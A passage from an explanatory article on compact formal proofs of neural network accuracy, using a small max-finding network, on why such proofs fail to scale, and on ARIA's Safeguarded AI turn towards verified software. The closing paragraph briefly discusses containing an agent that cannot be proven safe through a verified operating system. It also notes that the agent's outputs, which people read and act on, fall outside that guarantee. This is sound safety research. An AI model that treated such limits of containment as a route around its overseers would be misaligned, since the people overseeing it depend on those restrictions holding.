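A shorter proof has to use knowledge of how the network works. The team got this knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They found a simple algorithm in which the network attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to into its answer. On average, each number gets 3.44 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller.

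For the sequence 49, 10, 50, 3, this means that 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all of the rest. Copying a number raises its score, on average, by 21.68 compared with any other number. The score for 50 is therefore higher than the score for 49 by about

(0.77 − 0.23) × 21.68 ≈ 12

For the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the three copies of 49 together get 47% of the attention and 50 gets 53%. The lead shrinks to about 1.5, so small errors elsewhere in the network can decide the answer. (These are averages over all the networks, and a real proof uses the actual weights.)

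The first shortcut reduces the number of sequences to check. Fix the largest number m, the last number in the sequence and a wrong answer w. If the order of the earlier numbers doesn't matter, w beats m only when

e<sup>a(t₁)</sup>d(t₁) + e<sup>a(t₂)</sup>d(t₂) + e<sup>a(t₃)</sup>d(t₃) + e<sup>a(t₄)</sup>d(t₄) > 0

Here t₁ to t₄ are the four numbers, a(t) determines how much attention the number t gets, and d(t) is how strongly t favours w over m. Each number's term in the sum depends only on that number. So replacing all the numbers other than m and the last one with copies of whichever of them has the largest term cannot make the sum smaller.

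Checking 50, 49, 49, 3 and 50, 10, 10, 3 is therefore enough to show that the network answers 50, 49, 10, 3 correctly. Every sequence that needs checking contains at most three different numbers, and there are only 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, ways to choose three numbers from 64, even if order matters. This number stays the same for longer sequences, although the proof must also cover how many times each number appears.

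The order of the numbers has a slight effect in the real networks, so the proof assumes the worst case for that effect. It also counts a sequence as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions fails, even if the network gets the original right. The proven lower bound is therefore below the true accuracy.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (rounded) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
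| Check sequences of at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Shorter proof with careful error estimates | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one of the refinements | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. To shorten the proof further, the team had to avoid checking every choice of three numbers. The shorter proofs treat the tables of numbers that control attention and copying as simple patterns plus small errors. In the attention table, one pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next, so this description is very accurate. Even so, the guarantee drops to 70%.

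Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs and found that shorter proofs require more understanding of the network, and that at a given length, a more accurate understanding gives a tighter bound. Each proof consists of a general argument, valid for every network of this design, and a calculation with one network's weights. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length.

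### Why small errors defeat large proofs

The shorter proofs lose so much because they must assume the worst about everything they don't explain. For example, the networks have a direct connection from the last number to the answer, which bypasses the attention mechanism. It contributes almost nothing to accuracy, but changes the scores by about 2.5 on average. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the right answer led by only 1.5, so unless the proof calculates the changes individually, it must assume that they favour the wrong answer and count the sequence as an error. One short proof that estimated them too crudely guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, whereas a program that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time.

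The problem gets worse in a larger network. If a million errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and their sum is typically around 1,000. A proof that can't show that they cancel must allow for a sum of 1,000,000. The allowance also grows with each layer, because each layer receives the errors of the one before. If the proof has to allow for an error doubling at every layer, then after 100 layers it must allow for a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, even if the real error stays small.

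Language models also have much larger vocabularies. With 100,000 tokens instead of 64 numbers, there would be 10<sup>15</sup> choices of three tokens to check. The argument that checking three tokens is enough also works only for this simple design. Trying every text of 1,000 tokens would take 10<sup>5,000</sup> runs.

An AI that is good at finding proofs might discover patterns in the weights that people missed, which would explain some of the apparent noise. But if part of a network really has no pattern, there may be no short proof of a useful limit to find. Code that can't be described briefly is rare among the libraries Claude worked on, because their developers needed to understand it themselves. Networks are trained without any such requirement. Following the advice to design systems for verification would therefore mean training networks whose weights have a simpler structure, which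 would probably make them somewhat less capable.

Compact proofs can also help test explanations of how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes such explanations good, uses them this way. An accurate explanation should lead to a tight limit, and a simple one should lead to a short proof. Researchers can then compare two explanations without relying on which one sounds more convincing. This is useful for understanding networks even if nobody ever proves a large one safe.

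### A turn towards software

By 2026 some of the people behind guaranteed safe AI were putting more emphasis on the first hope. An issue of the programme's newsletter, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), announced a turn towards AI security. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who wrote the 2024 paper with 16 others, published a new version of the plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Ammann (2026) begins by observing that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but the ability to check it has not kept up.

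That year the programme invited proposals for security-critical software, ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. Keystone is one of the projects the programme funds. The work may still help to contain an AI system that nobody can prove safe. If a verified operating system lets an agent write to only one folder and gives it no network connection, those restrictions hold whatever the model's weights contain. But people will read what the agent writes and act on it, and the theorem about the operating system does not cover the consequences.
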